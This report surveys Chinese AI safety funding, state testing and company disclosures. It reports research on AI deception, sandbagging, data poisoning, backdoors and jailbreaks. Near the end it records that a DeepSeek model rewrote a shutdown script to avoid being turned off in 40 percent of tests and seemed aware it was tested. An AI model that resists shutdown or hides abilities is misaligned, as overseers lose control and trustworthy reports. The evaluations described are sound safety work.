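In January 2024 Sixth Tone reported that, in Concordia AI's judgement, the Chinese state had not yet made a major investment in safety research, whether through NSFC grants or through government plans and pilot projects. Some university groups were already doing such research, presumably out of general budgets, but Concordia AI found a lack of funding reserved for safety. Sixth Tone mentioned one possible sign of change, a grant programme announced in December 2023 for the safety and evaluation of generative AI.

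The table covers that programme and five other calls for proposals up to mid-2026. For the two rounds of the explainable AI plan, the total is the planned number of projects multiplied by the planned funding per project.

| Call | Planned funding (yuan) | Topics on or near safety | Frontier safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFC, generative AI (probably the December 2023 programme) | 3 million in total | 2 of 6: aligning large models with values and safety requirements; automated evaluation | Possibly some of both topics |
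| NSFC, call that includes attacks on AI models (by May 2024) | 20 million in total | 1 of 11: tampering with training data, hidden triggers, misleading inputs, fairness, reliability | A small part |
| NSFC with China Unicom (by May 2024) | 2.6 million per project | 1 of 19: speech synthesis, including value alignment and bias | Little or none |
| NSFC, explainable AI plan, 2025 | 48–60 million in total | None of 17 devoted to safety; several touch on explainability or reliability | None named |
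| NSFC, explainable AI plan, 2026 | 22–30 million in total | None of 11 | None named |
| National programme on next-generation AI, 2026, first round | Not in the public notice | Visible only after login | Unknown |

### The first grants for alignment

By May 2024 Concordia AI was slightly more hopeful. It wrote in *The State of AI Safety in China* that national science funders had begun to give AI safety more attention, and that the NSFC was accepting applications for its first projects on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values.

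The 3 million yuan call, worth about $400,000, is probably the December programme, because its two safety topics match Sixth Tone's description. The NSFC gave safety two of the six topics in this small call, or a third, which is the share of research money the scientists wanted for safety. Concordia AI gives the call's total but not the number of projects or the sum for each, so its figures don't show safety's share of the money. If the NSFC divided the money equally among the six topics, safety and evaluation received 1 million yuan.

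One million yuan is not much even by the NSFC's standards. In 2025 the foundation awarded 37.07 billion yuan to 58,800 projects (Li, 2026, *NSFC supports nearly 59,000 science projects with over $5 billion in funding*), an average of about 630,000 yuan each. At that rate, 1 million would pay for one or two ordinary grants.

If the 20 million yuan call were also divided equally among its topics, the safety topic would get about 1.8 million yuan. That topic includes data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, and backdoors, hidden triggers that make a trained model misbehave. Concordia AI counts resistance to attack as part of AI safety, and a backdoor in a very capable model could be dangerous. But researchers can also use the grant to protect a face-recognition gate. The topic also includes fairness and reliability, which any commercial developer has reasons to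 work on.

The third call, with the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom, offered more per project, but its relevant topic was large speech models, with value alignment and bias as parts of the work. Adding the full funding for one such project to the two equal shares gives about 5.4 million yuan ($750,000), a rough estimate of what the three calls might have provided for safety in a broad sense. It probably overstates the funding for work on severe risks.

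"Value alignment" is ambiguous in China. FLAMES, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests language models against ordinary principles of harmlessness and also against Chinese values such as harmony. A team with an NSFC alignment grant might therefore study how to keep a powerful model from deceiving its operators, or how to make a chatbot's answers politically acceptable, which is closer to content security.

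### What the explainable AI plan pays for

The NSFC has a larger and longer-running programme whose name suggests an overlap with safety, the Major Research Program on Explainable and Generalizable Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Methods. The 20 million yuan call may have been an earlier round of this programme, since the NSFC issued similar calls in 2022 and 2023. According to the NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), the programme's aims include overcoming the "poor robustness" and "poor explainability" of deep learning. Bengio and colleagues named the same two weaknesses when they asked for a third of AI budgets. However, the NSFC says the programme's wider purpose is to support China's dominant position in international science and technology competition.

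The foundation planned to fund three sizes of project in 2025:

- about 15 exploratory projects of 400,000 yuan each, over three years
- about 6 "key support" projects of 3 million yuan each, over four years
- about 3 "integration" projects of 8 to 12 million yuan each, over four years

Any one of the integration projects would cost more than twice as much as the whole generative AI call. One requires a team to design a new kind of large language model that separates memory from reasoning, and to train a model of at least 7 billion parameters from scratch to show that the design works. That is small by the standards of frontier AI, but a safety team with 1 million yuan could hardly afford to train a model of that size, though it could test models built by others.

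Most of the 17 research topics have little to do with keeping AI under control. They include nuclear fusion, metals, virtual cells and the generation of engineering shapes. Where the NSFC asks for explainability, it usually wants a specialised tool whose workings an expert can follow, such as one for diagnosing rare diseases or analysing chemical reactions. This can help a doctor catch a mistaken diagnosis, but researchers worried about loss of control face the harder question of whether a general-purpose model is pursuing a hidden aim. The word "robustness" appears only once in the topic descriptions, where it refers to the grids that engineers use in physical simulations.

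Three topics are closer to AI safety. One covers the basic theory of deep learning, including how to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. Another covers the fundamental problems of large models, such as how step-by-step reasoning works and why new abilities emerge as models grow. If researchers could predict those abilities, developers would be less likely to discover a dangerous one after release. But the NSFC includes training stability and sample efficiency in the same topic, so a successful project might mainly help companies build stronger models more cheaply. The third topic combines formal logic with deep learning to make AI reasoning more reliable, chiefly by proving mathematical theorems.

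If the two theory topics received an equal share of the exploratory money, the NSFC funded one project on logic, and all of this counted as safety, the total would be 5.4 million yuan, about a tenth of the plan's funding. Under a strict definition that counts only topics about severe risks, the total is zero, because none of the 17 topics deals with deception by AI systems, loss of human control or dangerous misuse. One topic involves building a large model of proteins and genetic sequences and designing biological components that can survive extreme conditions, but the NSFC's description of it does not mention biosecurity.

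The 2026 round was about half the size. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026), a summary for the university's own faculty, gives about 5 projects of 2 million yuan and 4 of 3 to 5 million. The 11 project titles cover topics such as quantum physics, fusion reactors, aircraft engines and pathology. The closest to safety is a theoretical framework for how deep neural networks learn and change. A project could include some safety work that its title doesn't mention, but the list was clearly not designed to fund safety research. University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) similarly describes an NSFC call from early 2026 as part of a broad effort to bring AI into scientific discovery, with fairly modest individual grants.

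A better candidate is a topic on formal verification for systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, in the NSFC's separate plan for intelligent software that year. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, and is one possible route to the "safe by design" systems that the IDAIS scientists asked for in Shanghai in 2025. The NSFC planned about 12 of these larger projects across 13 topics, at 2.8 million yuan each, so verification would probably get one grant or none. Today's most capable models are also much harder to specify than the hybrid systems in the topic's title.

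### A national programme with a restricted guide

The largest uncertainty concerns the National Science and Technology Major Program on next-generation AI, which opened the first round of its 2026 competition in June. According to NYU Shanghai's notice, *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026), applicants have to log in to an online system to see the full guide, including the research topics. The notice gives eligibility rules and deadlines but no budget.

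Each project can have up to five sub-projects and ten institutions, so the grants are presumably larger than most of the NSFC's. A single safety project of that size might exceed the total for everything in the NSFC calls that plausibly counts as safety, but the programme may not include any safety topics. The guide is restricted, though any eligible scientist can read it, and whether the programme funds safety may become clear when universities announce their grants or researchers acknowledge them in papers. Until then, its safety funding is best recorded as undisclosed, since there is no basis for entering either zero or an estimate.

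Under the eligibility rules, a scientist who leads an ongoing project under this programme or the National Key R&D Program, the other main scheme of this kind, cannot apply to lead a new one. Core team members can take part in no more than two projects across these schemes, counting the new application. Such rules spread money among more people, which is reasonable in a large field, but in a field with a few dozen established groups they could leave a safety topic short of qualified leaders, particularly if the same professors already hold national grants for other AI work.

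### Cities and provinces

Local governments addressed frontier safety in their large-model policies sooner than the central government did. Sixth Tone reported that Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu had introduced measures to promote large models or artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most tasks. Some of these measures called for research on aligning AGI with human intentions, and Beijing's called for benchmarks for evaluating the safety of AI systems.

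Concordia AI's May 2024 report adds policies from Zhejiang, Anhui and Fujian. Across the local policies, it finds provisions on early warning of risks, supervision before deployment, safety testing and watermarking, but it gives no funding amounts for any of them. The municipal safety institutes in Beijing and Shanghai have not declared their budgets either.

Local support may be worth more than it appears, because a city can give a laboratory office space or computing time, or pay its staff, without announcing a safety grant. The provisions could also have produced very little, since an official could satisfy a clause on evaluation by paying for tests of how well a model performs rather than how safe it is.

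### Safety in the Five-Year Plan

The central government gave AI safety much more space in its 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030 and was taken up by the national legislature in March 2026. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a special edition of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, reviews all 30 of the plan's references to AI. The drafters want stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, better laws and ethical guidelines, and risk management over the whole life of an AI system. The risk management provisions include safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in language very close to what Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025.

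Five-year plans influence budgets and officials' incentives for years, so this language matters in practice. It is less clear whether it promises money for research. The previous plan mentioned AI safety only briefly, but it called for "accelerating AI safety technology innovation", which a science official could readily turn into a research programme. The new text is longer and, as Concordia AI describes it, mostly about regulation and preparedness. A ministry could carry out much of it by improving registration procedures and running emergency drills. The drafters name only data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy as risks, and addressing these doesn't require research on losing control of advanced AI.

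The NDRC, the state planner, first mentioned safety in AI research in its 2025 annual report. In its 2026 report it was slightly more specific, calling for "accelerating the construction of an AI safety risk prevention and control framework". This could cover research, testing, monitoring or new rules.

Concordia AI's account mentions neither a sum nor a responsible agency for any of these safety commitments. On the economic side, the NDRC's director, Zheng Shanjie (郑栅洁), cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. That projection is not a budget, but it gives officials something to measure their success by, and the safety passages seem to offer nothing comparable.

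Ministers also differed in what they emphasised. The industry minister, Li Lecheng (李乐成), singled out safety and said that AI must remain under human control. The science minister, Yin Hejun (阴和俊), whose ministry oversees the NSFC, briefly listed AI among the frontier technologies needing stronger research. *The State of AI Safety in China* summarises an earlier essay in which Yin wrote that "development is the greatest security" but also asked for equal emphasis on development and governance. A minister with both views could fund safety research, but would probably want to know how it helps development.

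The NSFC's own plan for 2026 to 2030 might be more likely than the national plan to contain a research commitment. The foundation approved a draft outline in spring 2026. According to Li, NSFC director Dou Xiankang (窦贤康) said the plan aims to strengthen basic research, support major national needs, and train scientists. AI safety could fit under any of these aims. Dou also reported that the NSFC had created joint funds with private companies and a separate track for young research teams. Either could fund safety research if a company or a reviewing panel wanted it.

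### Why the NSFC's total cannot give the share

The scientists' one-third proposal concerned AI budgets, so safety grants' share of the NSFC's total awards is almost irrelevant to it. The 3 million yuan generative AI funding call, for example, equals about 0.008 percent of the 37.07 billion yuan that the foundation awarded in 2025.

The NSFC funds basic research across the natural sciences. Its 17 major research plans open in 2026 included ones on AI, batteries, coastlines, immunity, metallurgy and RNA. CGTN's *China boosts 2026 science funding, focusing on basic research* (2026) reports a budget of 41.86 billion yuan for the year, spread over 18 programme categories such as general projects, youth grants and regional funds. The categories are based on the type of grant or applicant, so they don't show how much goes to AI.

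CGTN describes the 2026 budget as 6.09 percent above 2025 spending, which implies that the NSFC spent about 39.5 billion yuan in 2025, more than the 37.07 billion it awarded. This is probably because grants are paid out over several years, so spending in 2025 included instalments on older projects. Anyone calculating a share of the total would have to use either awards or spending consistently.

The NSFC's total funding for AI research is missing. If 1 percent of its 2025 awards went to AI, a third of that would be about 124 million yuan, or 1.24 billion if the share were 10 percent. Both percentages are hypothetical, and the real total would still exclude funding from the science ministry's programmes, the provinces and companies.

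The amount going to safety is just as uncertain, because the calls in the table are only part of what the NSFC funds. In many of its ordinary competitions, scientists propose their own subjects, so a young professor at Peking University could win a grant to study deception in language models even if the NSFC had never announced a safety programme. Yicai Global's *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026) reports a sharp rise in support for young scientists in 2026, which may help such researchers.

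Searching the titles of funded projects would be a start, but the problem of definitions would arise again. A search for *anquan* would return projects on network security, food safety and mine safety, while the title of a project on the inner workings of language models might not contain the word at all. A careful count would require reading project summaries and sorting them by the risk they address. The NSFC could count these projects far more easily than an outsider could, by adding a category for AI safety to its application forms.

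### More papers without a visible budget

Even so, Chinese research on frontier AI safety has grown quickly. In its July 2026 report on the field, Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The average in early 2024 was nearly 15 a month. The number of key research groups rose from 11 in 2024 to 28, of which 20 are at universities. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

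A good part of the money for this research is probably public, in the form of salaries, student stipends, computing time and general grants, since most of the groups work at universities and the most prominent laboratory has state backing. Concordia AI's January 2024 judgement was about major, deliberate investment, and the grants published since then do not clearly overturn it. But the small size of those grants does not show that the Chinese state pays for almost no safety research.

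The growth in papers could also be an argument against reserving money for safety research, since researchers evidently took up the subject without it, but this argument works best for cheap research. A small team can look for ways around the safeguards of a model that anyone can download, and publish the results within months. Studying the inner workings of the largest models, or training several versions of one to compare their behaviour, takes far more computing power and longer commitments. A dedicated programme would make the most difference to these larger projects, but a count of papers gives them no more weight than cheaper work.

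Funding was still under discussion in October 2026, when it was one of the subjects of Concordia AI's 15 October newsletter. On 20 October, EconoTimes noted that figures for targeted funding were lacking and that counts of research papers cannot replace them. It also quoted Nick Corvino, who wrote in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money".

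State grants in their present form are unlikely to help these independents. Applicants to the NSFC's explainable AI plan in 2025 needed a senior professional title and an employer registered with the foundation, and the rules excluded postdoctoral researchers and graduate students. Charity is the obvious alternative, but the available statistics are too broad to show whether it reaches them. Donors in China gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, by one estimate that EconoTimes cites, but the estimate has no separate figure for AI safety. Foreign nonprofits must either register an office in China or run temporary projects through a Chinese partner, and the money for those projects has to pass through the partner's bank account.

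## Safety testing and safety staff in state laboratories and companies

Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, are the main state bodies that publish safety tests of Chinese AI models. There are no public figures for what either spends on this work or how many people do it, so outsiders have to judge its scale by the results. Companies publish even less, although the one-third call was also addressed to them.

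### Shanghai AI Laboratory's warning lines

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a procedure for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from advanced models. They also published test results for Chinese and foreign models. According to AI Frontiers, China had until then engaged little with risks such as deception by AI systems or help with weapons of mass destruction. The laboratory addressed both risks and used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software.

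The first round covered seven areas of risk, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, describe roughly as follows:

- cyberattacks: finding weaknesses in computer systems and exploiting them
- biological and chemical weapons: hazardous knowledge, and help with laboratory procedures that go wrong
- persuasion and manipulation: shifting the opinions of people or of other models in conversation
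- deception: lying under pressure, or hiding abilities during a test ("sandbagging")
- uncontrolled AI research: pursuing a hidden aim during development, or picking up unsafe habits from stored memories and home-made tools
- self-replication: installing a working copy on another machine without human supervision
- collusion: several AI agents cooperating to cheat people out of money or information

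The laboratory judges the results against two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a danger the laboratory considers intolerable.

| Zone | Test results | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the two lines | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red | Beyond the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

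As a hypothetical example, a model might cross the yellow line for biology when it can solve laboratory problems as well as a trained scientist, and the red line when there is good evidence that a novice could make a pathogen with its help. The gap between the lines gives a developer time to add safeguards before the danger becomes severe.

In July 2025, every recent model the laboratory tested fell in the green or yellow zone. A green result can mean that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. If a company's model crossed a red line, the laboratory could publish the finding and alert officials, but it has no authority to make the company stop.

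### Thirteen models in February 2026

For their February 2026 update, Liu and colleagues tested 13 models that were available by the end of January. Eight came from six Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu) and five from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They tested no DeepSeek models and none of the laboratory's own. The new experiments covered five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical weapons.

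In the cyber tests that required a model to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text, models quickly solved easy and medium-difficulty tasks but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own mistakes. These limits may not last long. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an American evaluation group, that the length of task an AI agent can complete half the time doubles about every seven months.

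The result on deception is more worrying for anyone who adapts an existing model. Flaws in between 1 and 5 percent of the training examples were enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. A company that retrains an open model on its own slightly contaminated data could cause this without noticing.

The laboratory also tested remedies, with mixed success. Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones, but training models to resist persuasion reduced the shift in their opinions by up to 62 percent without weakening their general abilities. Written safety reminders gave only superficial protection against agents picking up unsafe habits as they work.

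This is frontier safety research, and its list of risks resembles the British institute's. The update has 21 authors, all at the laboratory, including its director, Zhou Bowen. That is the closest figure to a count of its safety staff, but not a very good one, because some authors may be students or work mainly on other things, and the laboratory may have other safety researchers who took no part.

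### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT has tested models since April 2024. Its best-documented results on misuse come from a July 2025 assessment of 15 open-source coding models (nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek). It rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese.

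CAICT published the full results that November, and Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China summarises them. Non-experts who asked for attack software in ordinary language got working code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of the more sophisticated malicious prompts, but resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for a harmful purpose.

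These tests check whether a model helps an attacker, which goes well beyond content security. But CAICT's other work in 2025 was narrower. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* notes that the benchmark's first update that year covered only hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. All 15 models tested hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time.

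CAICT's priorities help explain the choice of subjects. In its November 2025 report, it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control over human-level AI "medium-low" priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, but it still recommended long-term monitoring. The report does not cover biological or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's head had warned about them in Shanghai four months earlier. CAICT also acknowledged that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to frontier risks.

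### Results without names

CAICT anonymises most of what it publishes, as ChinAI points out. Readers of the coding results know which three companies built the models, but generally not how each model did. Alibaba had nine models in the test and only four models overall received one of the two better ratings, so at least five of Alibaba's were medium or high risk. The two high-risk models could belong to any of the three companies.

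In another case CAICT reported that harmful output from "a domestic reasoning large model released in 2025" rose by 200 percent when testers tried to provoke it. CAICT did not name the model, so a hospital or bank using it would not know to switch to a safer product. Independent researchers can't repeat the test or check whether the next version is better, and the developer does not have to explain the result in public.

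CAICT has reasonable grounds for withholding names. It recruits participants through the AI Industry Alliance, and companies might stay away if bad scores led to bad publicity. CAICT could also still tell the developer or its parent ministry the results. But recruitment is a weak reason to withhold the names of open-source models, which anyone can download and test without the developer's permission. CAICT could also give developers a few months to fix a problem before publishing the name, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

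### The 2026 round

On 10 February 2026 CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which adds tests for deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. It also adds tests for agents and for specific settings such as energy, finance and transport. AI Safety in China calls this the benchmark's most comprehensive overhaul so far.

The tests that CAICT offered for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark. Companies could register to have products such as coding models, AI smartphones and development platforms assessed in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise the results. Participation was voluntary, so a company could have its phone assistant certified without ever submitting its most capable model for a test of deception.

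Early results for 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This matters because developers have learned from years of Chinese regulation to control what a model writes, but an agent can do damage without writing anything offensive. In spring 2026 it was unclear when CAICT would test for the full set of frontier risks and publish the findings.

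The other state-led benchmark, on which the authorities began work in July, seems to have more familiar concerns. Chen mentions data leaks and hallucinations.

### A standards group that cannot give orders

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, announced a dedicated AI safety working group on 20 March 2026. Until then it had handled AI mainly in a group for emerging technologies, alongside subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs the new group, and AI Safety in China lists four vice-chairs:

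- Zhang Zhen (张震), from CNCERT, the national cybersecurity response centre
- Wei Kai (魏凯), from CAICT
- Sheng Xiaobao (盛小宝), from a police research institute
- Hou Yuanwei (侯元伟), from a national centre that evaluates the security of information technology

The list combines Zhou and Wei, who belong to CnAISDA's circle, with people from CNCERT and TC260, which are outside it. The chair advocates frontier safety, while three of the four vice-chairs come from police or cybersecurity bodies, so the group covers both senses of *anquan* (safety and security). A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* described Zhou's laboratory as one of the more safety-minded organisations in China, and saw the group as a sign that officials are starting to think these issues through.

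At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising one another's test results. TC260 published more ordinary priorities four days later, covering the grading of AI applications by risk, the maturity of organisations' safety procedures, human-like chat services, agents, guardrails and data protection. Standards for agents and guardrails could well include loss of control or weapons, but TC260 lists neither as a separate subject. The group is also supposed to propose an overall system of AI safety standards. TC260's existing blueprint dates from January 2025, before the later versions of its risk framework, so a new edition would best show how much of Zhou's agenda the committee has accepted.

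The working group drafts standards but cannot compel anyone to follow them. Most standards in China are recommendations unless a regulator makes them part of a rule, as happened with the safety self-assessments that chatbot developers file before launch. If the Cyberspace Administration asked for tests of self-replication or weapons knowledge in the same filing, a standard from Zhou's group would have real influence.

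Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, has said that Chinese rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming. In an interview that ChinAI summarises, Zhang said the rules rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on "timely reporting to the government".

### What companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance. The text closely follows the commitments that developers from several countries made at the Seoul summit that May. In Seoul, companies agreed to give their safety processes sufficient resources but did not specify an amount. AI Frontiers' account of the Chinese commitments does not mention a minimum size for safety teams or a share of the budget for safety.

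DeepSeek did not join the renewal at CnAISDA's plenary in July 2025, and its reasons are not public. The revised text put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks, but in October 2025 AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Compliance was also patchy among foreign signatories.

The Alliance has kept collecting signatures. In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments on agent safety. There are also signs of restraint in particular products. AI Safety in China reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September and limits on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi in October. A staged release delays a company's product and may lose it customers, so it is better evidence of effort than a signature.

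### What they publish

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results out by launch day. About 13 others had some safety disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model, and the remaining 813 had no safety disclosure.

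The percentage probably makes the companies look worse than they are. A minor variant counts as much as a flagship model, and the period begins before many developers anywhere published such tests. Companies may also have tested in private, and the rules on chatbots require some testing. But having only nine results by launch day is hard to excuse, because a safety test can inform the decision to release an open model only if somebody sees the results beforehand.

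DeepSeek and Alibaba also did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), DeepSeek was one of three companies with failing grades, along with xAI in the United States and Mistral in France. The index measures openness more reliably than safety, because its seven reviewers relied largely on public documents and a secretive company with good internal practices would still score badly. The institute also campaigns for strict limits on AI.

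No Chinese developer is known to disclose what it spends on AI safety. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax had to publish long documents about their businesses to list on the stock market. AI Safety in China found these useful for seeing how the two companies talk about safety, but this doesn't show what safety work they pay for. Figures on staff are almost as scarce. Ant Group's unverified 2023 claim about its ethics staff is still one of the few on record.

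### ByteDance's data and *anquan* department

In summer 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up a department of around 1,000 people with the same rank as the units that run the company's main models and apps. Reports differ on the name of the department, which looks at first like the largest corporate safety team in China. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) uses "safety" in the name, while Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* uses "data and security".

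Both describe a department that mostly supplies training data. Its staff set data standards, buy and synthesise material, clean it and check its quality. One of its predecessors, a data team of about 100 people founded in 2023, included security and compliance staff as well as engineers and buyers. The department's head, Adam Wang (Wang Yinglei), previously ran live streaming and platform responsibility at TikTok.

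Some of this work can make a model safer. Liu and colleagues' finding about contaminated training data suggests that careful cleaning matters for honesty. But neither report mentions tests for dangerous abilities or research on human control. The only budget Cheng gives is for data to train coding models and "world models", which simulate physical surroundings. It had reached at least 10 million US dollars at the beginning of 2026 and was allowed to go higher. If ByteDance counted the whole department towards a safety target, it would be relabelling its data supply as safety work.

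ByteDance may have frontier safety researchers elsewhere, for instance in Seed, its model-building unit. The new department is just no evidence of how many.

### Whether the effort shows in the models

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform runs its own tests on Chinese and foreign models instead of relying on companies' claims. It gives each model a risk index for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Risk depends on both a model's ability to cause harm and the strength of its safeguards, so a company can improve its safeguards and still release a riskier model if that ability has grown.

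The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest risk index recorded in each of the four areas had risen over the previous year. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the increases were 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. The risk indices of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low. Those of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and then fell, which suggests that some Chinese developers had started to address the risks.

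In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safeguards against loss of control stagnated. The finding covers foreign models too, but one would expect it of the Chinese institutions described above, which have had legal and commercial reasons to make models refuse harmful requests for years and treat loss of control as a medium-low priority. In August AI Safety in China reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the rise may come from changed methods, since Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform in July. Even so, the rise suggests that safety work has not kept up with capabilities.

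Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November, was the most detailed check on a single Chinese company. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it, but the two companies agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek had no right to review or veto the findings. Concordia AI tested the model as a customer would use it, without access to its inner workings.

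The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested, and it was substantially safer than its predecessor. But Concordia AI stresses that a less capable model is not necessarily less risky to deploy, and this one was clearly worse than other models at avoiding persuasion on harmful topics. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. On some biological benchmarks it did better than human experts or other human baselines. Determined attempts to get around its safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails, which filter what goes in and out of the model, recovered 18 to 47 of those points.

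In tests for loss of control, the model showed little ability to copy or improve itself. But it rewrote a shutdown script to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant tests without guardrails and 12 percent of those with guardrails. Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting these results because the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, which may have changed its behaviour in either direction.

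If the number in the model's name is its release date, 13 August, the assessment appeared more than three months after launch. Anyone who had downloaded the model by then was running it without DeepSeek's guardrails, so the 40 percent figure is the relevant one for them unless they had added their own.

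## How Chinese safety resources compare with the target and with other countries

There appears to be no sound estimate of the share of Chinese AI research money that goes to safety. There is none for the United States or Britain either, so it is hard to tell how close any country is to the one-third target. Counts of research papers give a rough idea of how far China is from it, and a few foreign governments publish enough about their safety institutes to allow a comparison.

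### What a calculation would need

Checking whether a country meets the target would require its total spending on AI research, an agreed definition of safety work, and financial accounts from funders and companies that apply the definition.

China's total spending on AI research is hard to establish. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), private investment figures probably understate the country's AI spending, because government guidance funds (state-backed investment funds) put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Adding that money would not produce a total for research, because the firms also spend money on sales staff and equipment.

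Company accounts matter more than public ones for estimating the share of AI research spending that goes to safety, at least in the United States. Stanford HAI reports that the American government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while private investors put in $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. The public figure averages $1.7 billion a year. If private investment roughly tracks research spending, the government could spend all of its AI money on safety and raise the national share by less than one percentage point. The Chinese state plays a larger part in financing AI, so its budgets would cover more of the total, but they would still leave out spending by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

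Stanford HAI found that developers' transparency about their foundation models, the large models that other products are built on, declined in 2025 after improving the year before. It also found no standardised data for tracking progress on fairness, privacy or explainability. These qualities are easier to measure than safety spending, because outsiders can at least test a model for them.

### Estimates from research papers

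About 2 percent of AI research worldwide concerns safety, according to the best-documented estimate, *Still a drop in the bucket* by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO trained a machine-learning model to identify safety articles in a very large database of academic work, and found about 45,000 published between 2018 and 2023. The target of one third is roughly seventeen times the 2 percent share.

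ETO used a very broad definition that includes security and related concerns, so the share for severe risks alone must be lower. But ETO didn't count unpublished research or anything published only in Chinese. Its data also stops at 2023, and the share may well have risen since.

ETO does not give a separate percentage for China, but it finds that authors at Chinese institutions tend to make up a smaller share of safety research than of AI research in general. This suggests that safety makes up less than 2 percent of China's English-language AI research, which is below the world average.

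China has been catching up with the United States in the number of safety articles it publishes. In a later count covering 2019 to 2024, ETO found 6,772 safety articles with a Chinese author, 12 percent of the world total, and 11,829 with an American author. Chinese output grew by 365 percent over the period and American output by 66 percent. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences ranked second and third among all institutions, behind Carnegie Mellon.

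The number of safety papers is a poor measure of safety spending, as one study of the leading American companies shows. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, used a language model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's publication list as safety work or not, based on their titles. Safety's share of the output was rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at DeepMind, but falling at Anthropic.

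Readers soon pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate site that Finke had not searched, and that DeepMind publishes a lot of work on other sciences, which lowers the share of its output that is about safety. The most serious objection was that companies publish safety research but rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so public output can make a company look more devoted to safety than its budget would.

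This also complicates comparisons with China. Developers of open models often describe their training methods in some detail. A Chinese company that does so adds to its count of capabilities papers, and may look less interested in safety than an American competitor that spends the same share on safety but keeps its methods secret.

### What content security does to the share

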